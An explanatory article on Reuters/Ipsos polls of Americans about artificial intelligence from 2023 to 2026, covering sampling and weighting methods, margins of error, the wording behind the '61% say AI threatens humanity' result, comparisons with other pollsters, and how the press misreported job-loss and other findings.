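# AI questions in Reuters/Ipsos polls of Americans, 2023–2025

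## How the Reuters/Ipsos polls work and when they asked about AI

The Reuters/Ipsos polls are surveys of American adults that Ipsos, a French market research and polling company, conducts for the news agency Reuters. Most of their questions concern elections, the president and the economy, but since May 2023 some of the polls have also included questions about artificial intelligence. Two of the results are often cited in writing about AI. In May 2023, 61% of Americans saw it as a risk to humanity, and in August 2025, 71% were concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently. The reliability of such figures depends partly on who answered and how Ipsos found them.

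### Who runs the polls and how the results come out

Reuters commissions the polls, and Ipsos conducts the interviews online and in English. In documents from 2023, Ipsos names the client as Thomson Reuters, the agency's parent company. Ipsos has other media clients too, and Ipsos (2023) listed thirteen US media partners for that year, including the New York Times, ABC News and NPR. The company also polls on AI outside the Reuters series. Its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in August 2026, puts a Reuters/Ipsos result beside figures from the AI Monitor, a 32-country survey. "An Ipsos poll on AI" may therefore have different respondents and questions from a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

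Reuters tends to publish a news story about the results before Ipsos releases its own documents. Interviewing for the May 2023 poll ended on Monday, May 15, and Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* came out that Wednesday. Next came the topline, the document in which a pollster publishes the exact wording of each question and the overall results. An early version from Ipsos (2023) has May 18 in its file name. The gap was longer in 2025. The poll closed on August 18 and Reuters reported the job-loss finding that week, but the accompanying release, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), is dated August 25. Newspapers that reprint the Reuters story are passing on a reporter's paraphrase of the questions.

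Paraphrases of poll results can easily be wrong, so it is best to check them against the topline. On its overview page, Ipsos reports at one point that 44% of Americans "strongly oppose" data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI systems run. The topline for that poll, from June 2026, shows 24% strongly opposed and 21% somewhat opposed (Ipsos, 2026). The 44% combines the two groups (the missing point is due to rounding), and Ipsos describes it correctly a few lines earlier on the same page.

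Even a topline may not list every question Ipsos asked. The June 2026 topline contains a note that Ipsos was holding a run of questions "for future release".

### AI as one subject among many

All of these polls also asked about subjects other than AI. Ipsos titled the May 2023 topline "2024 Primary, Debt Ceiling & Issues Survey", and the Reuters story on AI also drew on answers about police funding and the risk of a recession. The August 2025 release covers AI and personal finances. The June 2026 questionnaire was more varied. Respondents rated Donald Trump and several possible presidential candidates, then gave views on NASA, mining the Moon and buying SpaceX shares. After the AI questions, they said whether they followed motor racing and whether they thought the White House lawn was a proper place for a mixed martial arts event.

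A survey advertised as being about AI may attract people with strong feelings on the subject, a problem that a general political survey mostly avoids. But a general survey includes only a handful of AI items (single questions, or single statements in a list that respondents rate), with little room for follow-up. Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In the June 2026 topline, the items on how concerned people are about AI come straight after a set on data centers. If the interview ran in the same order, respondents had been thinking about data centers, including hypothetical ones in their own community, just before they rated their concern about AI.

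### The waves that included AI

The table lists the Reuters/Ipsos waves, or rounds of interviewing, that included questions about AI. The two kinds of panel and the two measures of accuracy are explained later.

| Interview dates | Adults interviewed | Source of respondents | Stated accuracy, full sample | What the AI items dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–15, 2023 | 4,415 | Opt-in panel | ±1.8 points (credibility interval) | Negative effects of AI; risk to humanity |
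| July 11–17, 2023 | 4,414; about 2,600 for the AI items | Opt-in panel | ±1.8 points (credibility interval) | Use of ChatGPT at work |
| August 13–18, 2025 | 4,446 | KnowledgePanel | ±1.5 points (margin of error) | Specific harms; regulation |
| May 15–18, 2026 (later) | 1,271 | KnowledgePanel | ±2.8 points (margin of error) | Which party has the better approach to AI |
| June 3–8, 2026 (later) | 4,531 | KnowledgePanel | ±1.5 points (margin of error) | AI use; jobs; electricity prices; data centers |

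For July 2023, the Ipsos (2023) topline reports a sample of 4,414 and includes no AI questions; its topics range from the presidential race to abortion and school sports. The workplace questions about AI, however, had a sample of about 2,600. Ipsos most likely put them to only part of the full sample, perhaps people with jobs, and left them out of the election topline. Without published wording, those results deserve more caution than the others.

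A two-year gap follows. No Reuters/Ipsos question about AI has surfaced from 2024, or from 2025 apart from the August wave. The release for the large January 2024 poll, for instance, covers the Republican primary, Ukraine, Gaza and Hunter Biden. Ipsos may still have asked about AI, since the toplines are long, some questions stay unpublished, and a single AI question in a list of twenty could easily have passed without a headline. But Reuters does not seem to have published a widely noticed AI story based on its own polling in those months.

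The question codes in the toplines can help identify repeated questions. The last two digits of a code such as TM3145Y23 appear to give the year Ipsos first wrote the question. For example, the code for an item on identifying with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement ends in Y18, and the code for one on owning shares ends in Y16. In the June 2026 topline, the item about concern over "the increased use of Artificial Intelligence" has a code ending in Y23, while the codes for neighbouring items on jobs and electricity end in Y26. The first is therefore probably a reused question and the others are probably new.

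### Two ways of finding respondents

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. For a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites them to join, so nobody can volunteer. Because almost every adult had a known chance of selection, pollsters can use statistical theory to estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by chance alone.

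The 2023 waves used opt-in respondents. Ipsos states that the July sample came from its own online panel, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse other websites and sends them straight into a survey. Ipsos adds that the sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense". A population frame is the kind of list that a probability panel starts from. The May 2023 topline gives the same kind of accuracy figure for an online sample of nearly identical size, which is consistent with the same method.

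KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos used for the 2025 and 2026 waves, is a probability panel. According to the release for the January 2024 poll (Ipsos, 2024), the company draws households at random from the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses and invites the residents to join. It gives anyone without internet access a free tablet and connection. Including these people matters more for questions about AI than for most subjects, because adults who are offline at home would rarely appear in a river sample and presumably have less experience with AI than average.

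Ipsos moved two Reuters/Ipsos series to KnowledgePanel a year apart. On January 19, 2023, Ipsos (2023) announced that its Core Political survey, a shorter monthly poll, had switched. The AI questions of May 2023 were part of the larger issue polls, which stayed with the old method through the end of the year. According to the methods note in Ipsos' *Among Republicans, Trump leads the Republican primary, gaining ground since September* (2023), the wave of December 5–11, 2023 still came from the company's online panel. The next large poll for which Ipsos documents a method, that of January 3–9, 2024, used KnowledgePanel. Ipsos therefore changed the panel for the issue polls between those two waves, which complicates any comparison of the 2023 AI results with later ones.

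### Weighting

Neither kind of panel represents the country perfectly. Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, so Ipsos weights the answers. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of the sample, each member's answers count double, while members of over-represented groups count for less than one person each. To match several characteristics at once, Ipsos uses a procedure called raking, which adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample fits them all.

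In July 2023 Ipsos weighted responses by gender, age, race and ethnicity, region, education and party affiliation, using population targets from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. By August 2025 it had added household income and whether people live in a metropolitan area. In June 2026 it also weighted by how people voted in 2024.

Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured and has a target for. If people who join survey sites are keener on technology than others of the same age, education and party, weighting on the variables in these lists would not correct for that, and a 2023 result on AI would be off by an amount nobody can calculate. The error could go in either direction, since heavy internet users might like AI more or might have read more alarming things about it. KnowledgePanel reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because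 people can still decline the invitation.

### Margin of error and credibility interval

For a random sample, the margin of error is the range within which chance in the drawing of the sample would put the result 95% of the time. The August 2025 figure is simple to reproduce:

1.96 × √(1.11 × 0.25 / 4,446) ≈ 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly. Dividing it by the 4,446 respondents and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. In a normal distribution, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. An even split gives the largest margin of error; for a result near 70%, the margin is about 1.4 points.

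The 1.11 is the design effect, which measures the precision lost to weighting. When some answers count more than others, the result effectively depends on fewer people than the headcount suggests. Ipsos uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which multiplies the number of respondents by the sum of the squared weights, then divides by the square of the summed weights. With equal weights, the design effect is 1. If half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, it would be 1.25. At 1.11, the 4,446 respondents of August 2025 give about the same precision as an unweighted random sample of 4,000. The opt-in sample of July 2023 needed much heavier weighting. Its design effect was 1.5, so its 4,414 respondents were equivalent to only about 2,900.

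For that earlier wave, Ipsos states that margins of error "are not applicable to online non-probability polls" and instead reports a credibility interval, a measure from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with an assumption about which values are plausible, updates it with the survey answers, and reports the range that should contain the true figure with a given probability, usually 95%, if the model is right. To generalize from the respondents to the country, the model has to treat the weighted volunteers as if they were a random sample.

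The two measures are nearly the same size. For the July 2023 sample, the usual margin-of-error formula with a design effect of 1.5 gives 1.8 points, the same as the credibility interval Ipsos published. The published intervals for Democrats, Republicans and independents also match the formula. The topline also gives an "adjusted" interval of 3.3 points, which equals 1.8 plus 1.5 and looks like a mistake, since a design effect belongs under the square root. The two measures differ in how they are justified. Random selection supports the ±1.5 of 2025, while the ±1.8 of 2023 rests on an assumption that can't be tested with the poll's data. In its May 2023 story, Reuters called the interval "a measure of accuracy" and rounded it to 2 points, so readers had little chance of noticing the difference.

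Neither figure accounts for people who refuse to take part or can't take a survey in English, or for the effect of a question's wording. Surveying 4,446 people makes a result more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from a leading question.

Results for a party or an age group are less precise than results for all adults because they are based on fewer respondents. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so a group a quarter the size of the full sample has twice the margin. In the June 2026 poll, Ipsos gave margins of ±1.5 points for all adults, ±2.7 for Democrats and ±2.6 for Republicans. In the smaller May 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) gave ±5.5 for Democrats and ±5.0 for Republicans. The margin for the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. A gap between the parties therefore has to be more than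 roughly 4 points in the June poll, or more than 7 in the May poll, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

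## The question behind "61% say AI threatens humanity"

The 61% comes from one of four statements about AI that Ipsos asked respondents how much they agreed or disagreed with. The statement, listed third in the topline, was "the uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be so harmful that it may ...". Of all respondents, 35% somewhat agreed, which was the most common answer, and 26% strongly agreed, for a total of 61%. Another 22% disagreed (15% somewhat and 7% strongly), and 17% chose "don't know".

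Ipsos (2023) worded the statement slightly differently in its press release, summarizing the result as a belief that the effects could be so harmful "that it would risk humankind's future". The research project AI Impacts copied that sentence into its list of polls, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), so its readers see "would" where respondents saw "may". This small difference makes the statement sound more certain. Readers also need the exact wording to judge later results, such as the 58% agreement in August 2025 reported in Government Technology's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity*.

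Agreement was fairly even across the parties, at 67% of Republicans, 60% of independents and 59% of Democrats. The 8-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is probably not due to chance, but it is small for American politics. In the same poll, Ipsos found a 47-point gap between the parties on whether support for a border wall would make a candidate more attractive.

Reuters also reported results for groups that are not in the topline. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 70% agreed with the statement, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Among Evangelical Christians, 32% strongly agreed, compared with 24% of other Christians. These religious figures include only strong agreement, so they are not comparable with the 61%. Reuters did not give the number of respondents in any of these groups. Many Evangelicals are Republicans, so the religious and political gaps may overlap.

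### The items beside it

News stories often mix the 61% with results from other items in the poll. In the broadest of these, respondents rated how concerned they were about "the increased use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)". In total, 68% were concerned (33% very and 35% somewhat). Reuters described these people as concerned about "the negative effects of AI", but the item mentioned no effects. Someone worried about students cheating on essays could give the same answer as someone worried about human extinction.

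The 68% also looks less remarkable next to the rest of the list it came from. Ipsos asked the same question about four other subjects:

| Subject | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 presidential election | 41% | 73% |
| The US defaulting on its debt | 34% | 69% |
| The increased use of AI | 33% | 68% |
| Random gun violence or a mass shooting hurting the respondent or their family | 34% | 66% |
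| A possible surge of immigration after the end of Title 42, a pandemic-era border rule | 36% | 65% |

All five totals fall within 8 points of each other. When a pollster names a problem that has been in the news and asks whether people are concerned, perhaps two-thirds will usually say yes. AI drew about as much concern as the other prominent issues of that spring, which is notable for such a new political subject, but it did not stand out among them.

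The other two items were agree–disagree items from the same list as the humanity statement. On whether AI "will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control", 67% agreed and 18% disagreed. On whether AI "is bad for humanity", 52% agreed and 29% disagreed. (The remaining statement, on a financial penalty for companies that replace workers with AI, had 62% agreement.)

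Of these statements, "bad for humanity" comes closest to an overall verdict on the technology, and the fewest respondents agreed with it. Since 61% agreed that AI may risk humankind's future and only 52% agreed that it is bad for humanity, at least 9% of respondents accepted the first statement but not the second. A person can reasonably expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is some chance of a disaster, so the 61% isn't a count of people who are against AI.

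### What it takes to agree

The humanity statement is heavily hedged with "could", "may" and the verb "risk", all of which express possibility. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but conceivable can honestly agree with it. Strictly speaking, respondents should disagree only if they think AI's effects could not even put humankind's future at risk, which is a much bolder position. This makes it less surprising that only 22% disagreed.

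The statement's reference to "the uncontrollable effects" of AI also implies that such effects exist, although 18% of respondents rejected a similar idea when Ipsos put it to them directly. These people had no clear way to answer. Some may have disagreed because they thought the effects were controllable. Others may have agreed that uncontrollable effects, if there were any, might be very harmful. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises pollsters to ask about one thing at a time because mixed questions produce answers that are hard to interpret.

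The order of the statements may have mattered too. In the topline, the statement about consequences that people can't control comes first and the one about humankind's future comes third. If respondents saw them in that order, they had just been thinking about loss of control. Ipsos does not state whether it shuffled the list. Such effects can be large. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of respondents who had just rated President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

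The agree–disagree format is a further problem because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, a habit known as acquiescence bias. According to Pew Research Center, this bias is more common among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger when an interviewer is present. The Ipsos poll was online, which should have reduced it. Pew recommends asking respondents to choose between two opposing statements instead. The journal article *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* describes the format's inflating effect as well known but finds that political scientists frequently overlook it.

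Pollsters usually measure bias toward agreeing by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Without bias, the share agreeing with the original should match the share rejecting its opposite. Ipsos did not do this for AI. All four AI statements were critical of the technology or of companies using it, so this bias would have pushed every result in the same direction.

However, the poll included two nearly opposite statements on another subject, the limit on federal borrowing. Ipsos asked whether Congress should refuse to raise the limit without a deal to cut spending substantially, and 51% agreed. It also asked whether Congress should raise the limit without conditions, to protect the country's creditworthiness. Anyone who agreed with the first statement should have disagreed with the second, but only 28% did. Among Democrats, 42% agreed with the first and 68% with the second.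 Those figures add up to 110%, so at least about 10% of Democrats agreed with both. Among Republicans, the minimum is about 8%.

Some of these people may have liked the reason in the second statement and missed the words "without conditions". Others may not have been paying attention, a known weakness of opt-in panels. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examined a set of experiments on opposite-worded questions and traced one of the reported relationships to inattentive and fraudulent answers in the original panel. It also found that attention checks did not fully solve the problem.

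Respondents in the May 2023 poll did not agree with every statement. Only 29% agreed that the debt-ceiling issue was overblown, and 47% disagreed. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, probably raised the 61%, but nobody can calculate by how much without a reversed statement, such as one saying that AI does not threaten humanity.

About six in ten respondents agreed with the idea that AI might endanger humankind's future when it was shown to them, and few rejected it. The figure doesn't measure how likely they thought the danger was or whether they had considered it before the interview.

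### Why other polls had such different numbers

Several other pollsters asked Americans about AI and the fate of humanity in 2023, and AI Impacts lists their results, dates and sample sizes. The pollsters include Monmouth and Quinnipiac universities, the polling companies YouGov and Public First, the research organization Rethink Priorities, and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution and whose poll YouGov carried out.

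| Date in 2023 | Pollster and sample | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Monmouth, 805 by phone | Worry about AI as an existential threat | 55% worried, 44% not |
| March 19 | Public First, 2,052 online | Whether there is a real risk of AI leading to a breakdown in civilization | 28% yes |
| April 3 | YouGov, 20,810 online | Concern about AI causing human extinction | 46% concerned, 40% not |
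| April 14 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 online | Whether extinction from AI is at least moderately likely | 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| May 15 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 online | Agreement that AI's effects may risk humankind's future | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
| May 22 | Quinnipiac, 1,819 by phone | Whether AI poses a danger to humanity or will benefit it | 54% danger, 31% benefit |
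| July 21 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 1,001 voters online | Concern about a threat to the existence of the human race | 76% at least somewhat concerned, 18% not at all |

The results range from 9% to 76%, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century can agree with the Ipsos statement, since 5% is enough for "may risk". Whether they told YouGov they were concerned would depend as much on their temperament as on that estimate. To answer Quinnipiac, they would have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits they expect. They would almost certainly not tell Rethink Priorities that extinction was moderately likely within ten years. The same beliefs can therefore produce a high figure when the question is whether a disaster is possible and a low one when the question is whether it is likely. The questions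 also cover different outcomes, since a future "at risk" could mean a collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of freedom, while extinction is only the worst case.

Rethink Priorities designed its poll to repeat and extend the YouGov poll from earlier that month. It asked about the likelihood of extinction, and also how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. According to AI Impacts, 44% worried "only a little bit" and 27% not at all. So most people who accept that AI might be dangerous probably don't spend much time thinking about it.

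The answer options account for some of the spread. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the 76% is made up of 24% who were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The only answer listed for people who weren't concerned was "not at all", so someone who was slightly worried had to choose between that and "somewhat". YouGov's own question in June 2025 still produced a much lower figure, with 43% very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

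It also matters whether respondents consider AI alone or alongside other dangers. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. When Public First asked people about seven potential dangers in 2023, AI ranked last on the risk of a breakdown in civilization. Public alarm about AI had hardly faded between the two polls, so the more likely explanation is that many people in 2017 were agreeing that AI was a serious threat without comparing it with nuclear war or a pandemic.

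Offering two opposing statements does not always produce less worried answers, however. Rethink Priorities found that 49% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. A month later, Ipsos found nearly the opposite split, 52% to 29%, on whether AI is "bad for humanity". But Quinnipiac also offered two sides, and 54% chose danger. Its options were not true opposites, since AI can be both dangerous and beneficial, and people who believed both had to choose one. The Quinnipiac result is probably the best outside support for the Ipsos finding. Quinnipiac polled in the same month as Ipsos using a different method, and a majority chose danger without being asked to agree with a statement.

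### How the press reported it

Reuters' headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), dropped all of the poll question's hedging. In the story's first sentence, Reuters came closer to the question by writing that AI "could put the future of humanity at risk". Later, Reuters wrote that the Americans who "foresee adverse outcomes" outnumbered the others by three to one. The actual ratio, 61 to 22, is slightly lower, and agreeing that something may happen is different from foreseeing it.

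Reuters asked three people for comment. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, compared the moment to the start of the nuclear era and called public opinion "consistent with the need to take action". Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist who founded Google X, found the concerns legitimate but thought the discussion neglected AI's purpose, including improving quality of life. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, suggested that Americans might not realize how much they already used AI. Reuters did not quote any of them on the wording of the question.

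The story also ranked AI below crime and the economy, which the topline does not support. It based the ranking on 77% support for more police funding and 82% worry about a recession. The 77% were people who would be more likely to back a presidential candidate who supported more police funding, and the item had no "don't know" option. The 82% were concerned about a recession if Congress failed to reach a deal and the government defaulted on its debt. Neither figure is comparable with agreement that AI may risk humankind's future. When Ipsos asked the same question about several problems, AI was about level with a debt default and gun violence.

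Other outlets repeated the Reuters figures but moved further from the poll's wording. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) presented the possible threat as an existing one. Business Insider reported that 61% believed AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", but the item did not use that phrase, which usually refers to extinction or something close to it. TechSpot wrote that "over two-thirds (61%)" of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. Two-thirds is about 67%, so the writer had evidently merged the 61% with the 68% from the concern item. TechSpot also described 70% of Trump voters as having "higher levels of concern", but that figure includes those who agreed only somewhat.

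HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* added the undecided 17% to the 61% to get 78% who either saw a potential threat or were "not willing to say otherwise". By the same arithmetic, 39% either rejected the idea or would not endorse it. The article also sensibly objected that nobody knew what risks the respondents had in mind, whether robots plotting human extinction or machines taking jobs. The full wording partly answers this objection. It refers to the future of humankind, so ordinary job losses are a poor fit. But it doesn't specify how the harm would come about, so a respondent who expected mass unemployment to wreck society could still have agreed.

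The most critical coverage was Ars Technica's *Poll* (2023), whose writer did not have the methodology or raw results at press time. The Ipsos release is dated May 16, the day before the Reuters story, but the full topline probably came out later. The objection that the methodology was unavailable no longer holds, although the poll's opt-in sample, described in the published methodology, is a separate problem.

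Ars Technica also suggested that "negative scare messaging" was affecting the public, and mentioned the pause letter, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Congress. A single poll can't show what changed people's minds, and Altman testified on the Tuesday, after interviewing had ended. The article also cited AI researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who considered the worry about an AI apocalypse misguided and wanted more attention to transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They were questioning whether the public should have this fear, not whether Ipsos measured it properly.

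Ars Technica's other complaint, that "AI" means different things to different people, is still valid. The topline does not define the term. In May 2023 many respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT, but some may have been thinking of the software that chooses which social media posts they see, and others of a future machine far more intelligent than any person. Ipsos recorded all their answers under the same item and asked no follow-up question to tell them apart.

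## Job loss, political chaos and other specific harms

In August 2025 Ipsos asked respondents how concerned they were about each of four possible harms from AI. In the topline (Ipsos, 2025), the AI items follow four items on other subjects that used the same scale. The table shows all eight, with the AI items in Ipsos's words.

| Subject | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Democrats (very or somewhat) | Republicans (very or somewhat) |
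|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security being unreliable or unavailable | 46% | 78% | 89% | 72% |
| "AI being used to cause political chaos by our rivals" | 41% | 77% | 85% | 78% |
| A recession | 36% | 73% | 91% | 58% |
| "AI putting too many people out of work permanently" | 30% | 71% | 78% | 70% |
| "People replacing their in-person relationships with AI companions" | 33% | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| "The amount of electricity required to use AI" | 28% | 61% | 69% | 55% |
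| Unauthorized immigration | 33% | 60% | 39% | 85% |
| The stock market | 19% | 58% | 70% | 53% |

About as many people were concerned about political chaos from AI as about Social Security, and nearly as many were concerned about job loss from AI as about a recession. Democrats and Republicans differed far less on the AI items than on most of the others. They were 33 points apart on a recession and 46 points apart on immigration, but the widest gap on AI was 14 points, over electricity, and there was almost no gap on AI companions.

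The ranking of AI harms depends on which answers are counted. Job loss comes second if "somewhat concerned" answers are included, and Davis (2025) ranked it this way in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur. Slightly more people were very concerned about AI companions than about job loss.

The topline shows no "don't know" answer for these items, so people without an opinion had to pick a level of concern or skip the question. Only 1% or 2% skipped. When Ipsos offered "not sure" on similar items in June 2026, 7% to 9% chose it. Some of the 41% who were "somewhat concerned" about job loss, and some of the 20% who were "not very concerned", may have had no real opinion. Another 8% were not concerned at all, making 28% unconcerned in total.

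### Concern is not a forecast

Concern about AI depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it seems, so people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect. The jobs item also leaves "too many" undefined. One person might take it to mean millions of jobs, another the closure of a local call centre.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults to forecast AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, and 10% expected little difference. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is also 71%, but the match is a coincidence because the two questions differ. Someone can expect fewer jobs without expecting permanent unemployment, for example if the population ages and fewer people want work. A retired person might also expect heavy job losses without being especially concerned.

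Several news outlets nonetheless turned the concern items into predictions:

- HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* correctly described 71% as concerned about jobs. Further down, the human resources publication listed things that Americans "believe AI will" do, including inciting political chaos (77%) and replacing in-person relationships (66%).
- The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* had 71% who "believe AI could permanently wipe out too many jobs". The word "could" makes this milder, but it is still a belief about what may happen.
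- The technology site eWeek, where Ticong (2025), in *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*, covered the results, used a headline in which 71% "say" AI could put people out of work permanently.

Reuters stayed closer to the question. Its reporters, Lange and Alper, quoted the key words of the jobs question and noted few signs of mass unemployment, with the jobless rate at 4.2% in July. But their opening sentence described Americans as "deeply concerned", although more people were somewhat concerned than very concerned.

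Davis made a different mistake, describing the respondents as "U.S. workers" who were "increasingly fearful". The poll sampled adults, as Davis wrote in the next paragraph, so it included retired people, students and others without jobs. "Increasingly" is also unsupported, because Ipsos had not asked about these four items in the 2023 poll.

Some of the misquotations seem to share an origin. Quartz put "too many people will lose their jobs" in quotation marks, and HCAMag had nearly the same phrase. Neither version appears in the topline, and both omit "permanently", the most alarming word in the item. The outlets may have copied shortened labels from a chart.

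### Political chaos, and whose rivals

Coverage varied most on the political chaos item. Lange and Alper wrote that 77% of respondents worried AI could be used to stir up political chaos, which they took as a sign of unease about realistic fake videos. Their example was a video President Trump had posted the month before, showing an arrest of Barack Obama that never happened. Government Technology and Davis both quoted the item as "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals".

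The question in the topline includes the phrase "by our rivals". Government Technology quoted the question inexactly but kept this important part, which Reuters left out. Respondents were rating chaos caused by somebody else. The question does not mention videos, so it could equally cover automated propaganda or an attack on voting systems.

"Our rivals" most naturally means foreign powers such as China or Russia. But the interview was largely about the two parties, Trump and the coming elections. If respondents saw the questions in the order the topline lists them, a committed Democrat or Republican could have taken the phrase to mean the other party. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned (54% to 37%), which fits either reading.

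Trump's video is a poor example of the foreign threat, since an American president posted it about a former president. It would fit only if the respondent was a Democrat who thought of Republicans as the rivals. The 77% figure shows that most Americans in both parties are bothered by the idea of a rival using AI to disrupt politics, but it doesn't measure how many object to American politicians sharing fake videos.

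### The country's jobs and one's own

Quartz opened its report on the August 2025 poll by saying that most Americans "fear for their jobs", and Ticong wrote that most saw AI as a threat to "their livelihoods". Ipsos had asked about people in general. In June 2026, it asked a more personal question, about the possibility that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work", and 53% of respondents were concerned (27% very and 25% somewhat, with the difference due to rounding).

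This 53% is hard to compare with the 71% from 2025, because the two polls were ten months apart and only the later one offered "not sure". A better comparison is with another item on the same list in the June poll, where 75% were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs "in some professions". At least 22% of adults were therefore concerned about other people's jobs but not about those in their own household. The professions item is also mild, since it would be true if even a few occupations disappeared.

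| Concerned in June 2026 about AI | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating jobs in some professions | 75% | 84% | 72% | 70% |
| Putting the respondent or someone in the household out of work | 53% | 61% | 47% | 51% |

Democrats were more concerned than Republicans on both items, but concern dropped by about the same amount in each party from the general threat to the personal one. Party loyalty may affect how much people worry about AI overall but have little effect on how exposed they think their own household is.

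The household question is still broader than one about the respondent's own job. A retired woman could be concerned about her husband's job, or a parent about the job of an adult son at home. But people in households where nobody has a job have little reason for concern, so the concerned share among working households may be higher than 53%. Ipsos did not publish the results by employment status.

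Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) found the worry spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education. The result for age is a little surprising, given how many older Americans have left work. Older people may have been thinking of younger relatives, or answering from a general dislike of AI. The story also overstated how many people were unworried, reporting that 37% did not worry about this "at all" when the topline has 15% not at all concerned and 22% not very concerned.

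Ipsos interviewed Americans on June 11–16, 2026, in a separate poll for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five workers with a high school education or less, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

### Who was using ChatGPT at work in 2023

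*ChatGPT fever spreads to US workplace, sounding alarm for some* (Reuters, 2023) reports that 28% of respondents to the July 2023 poll regularly used ChatGPT at work, while 22% said their employers explicitly allowed such outside AI tools. Another 10% said their bosses explicitly banned them, and about 25% did not know whether they were allowed. At least 6% of respondents must therefore have been using ChatGPT regularly at work without explicit permission.

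The 28% who regularly used ChatGPT at work were probably a share of workers rather than of all adults, though the base remains uncertain without a topline for these questions. Reuters gave the sample as 2,625 "adults", and Business Report's *Just how many employees are using ChatGPT for work?* changed this to "about 2,600 workers". The 2,625 people make up 59% of the full July sample of 4,414, and roughly six in ten American adults had a job at the time. Questions about an employer's rules would also make little sense to people without one. If the 28% did refer to all adults, nearly half of those with jobs would have been regular users, which is hard to believe for a product less than eight months old.

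Even for workers, 28% looks too high. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed adults on July 17–23, starting the day the Reuters/Ipsos interviews ended. Of those who had heard of ChatGPT, only 24% had ever used it, and 16% of the employed adults among them had used it for tasks at work (Pew Research Center, 2023). Including workers who had never heard of ChatGPT would lower the 16% further.

The most likely explanation is that the Reuters/Ipsos poll used an opt-in panel, whose members may be more enthusiastic about technology than average, while Pew recruits its panel by random sampling. The word "regularly" is also vague. In June 2026, 40% of adults said the statement "I regularly use Artificial Intelligence (AI)" described them at least somewhat well, but only 15% said it described them very or extremely well.

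In 2023 Reuters asked whether employers allowed these tools, and by 2026 some employers required them. In Ipsos' *Groundwork June 2026 Survey Topline AI Results* (2026), 39% of 1,309 employed respondents used AI at work at least a few times a month, 23% rarely did and 36% never did. Among those who used it at least a few times a month, about half did so only or mostly by choice, 14% only or mostly because their employer required it, and the rest for a mixture of the two reasons.

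### Military targets, education and companionship

In August 2025, Ipsos returned to the agree–disagree format for several other subjects. One statement was that the government "should NOT" use AI "to determine the target of a military strike". Of all respondents, 48% agreed, 24% disagreed and 26% didn't know, the highest "don't know" share for any AI item in the poll. Democrats agreed by 55% to 22% and Republicans by 45% to 30%.

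Lange and Alper reported that 48% thought the government should "never" use AI in this way. That is stronger than the statement, since a person can oppose a practice in general and still allow for an emergency. Lange and Alper also described the 24% as people who thought the government should allow it. This follows logically, but these respondents had to disagree with a negative sentence to express a positive view, and such sentences are easy to misread, which is presumably why Ipsos put "NOT" in capitals. The meaning of "determine" is also unclear. Respondents could have had in mind software that suggests targets to an officer or software that makes the final choice, which are very different.

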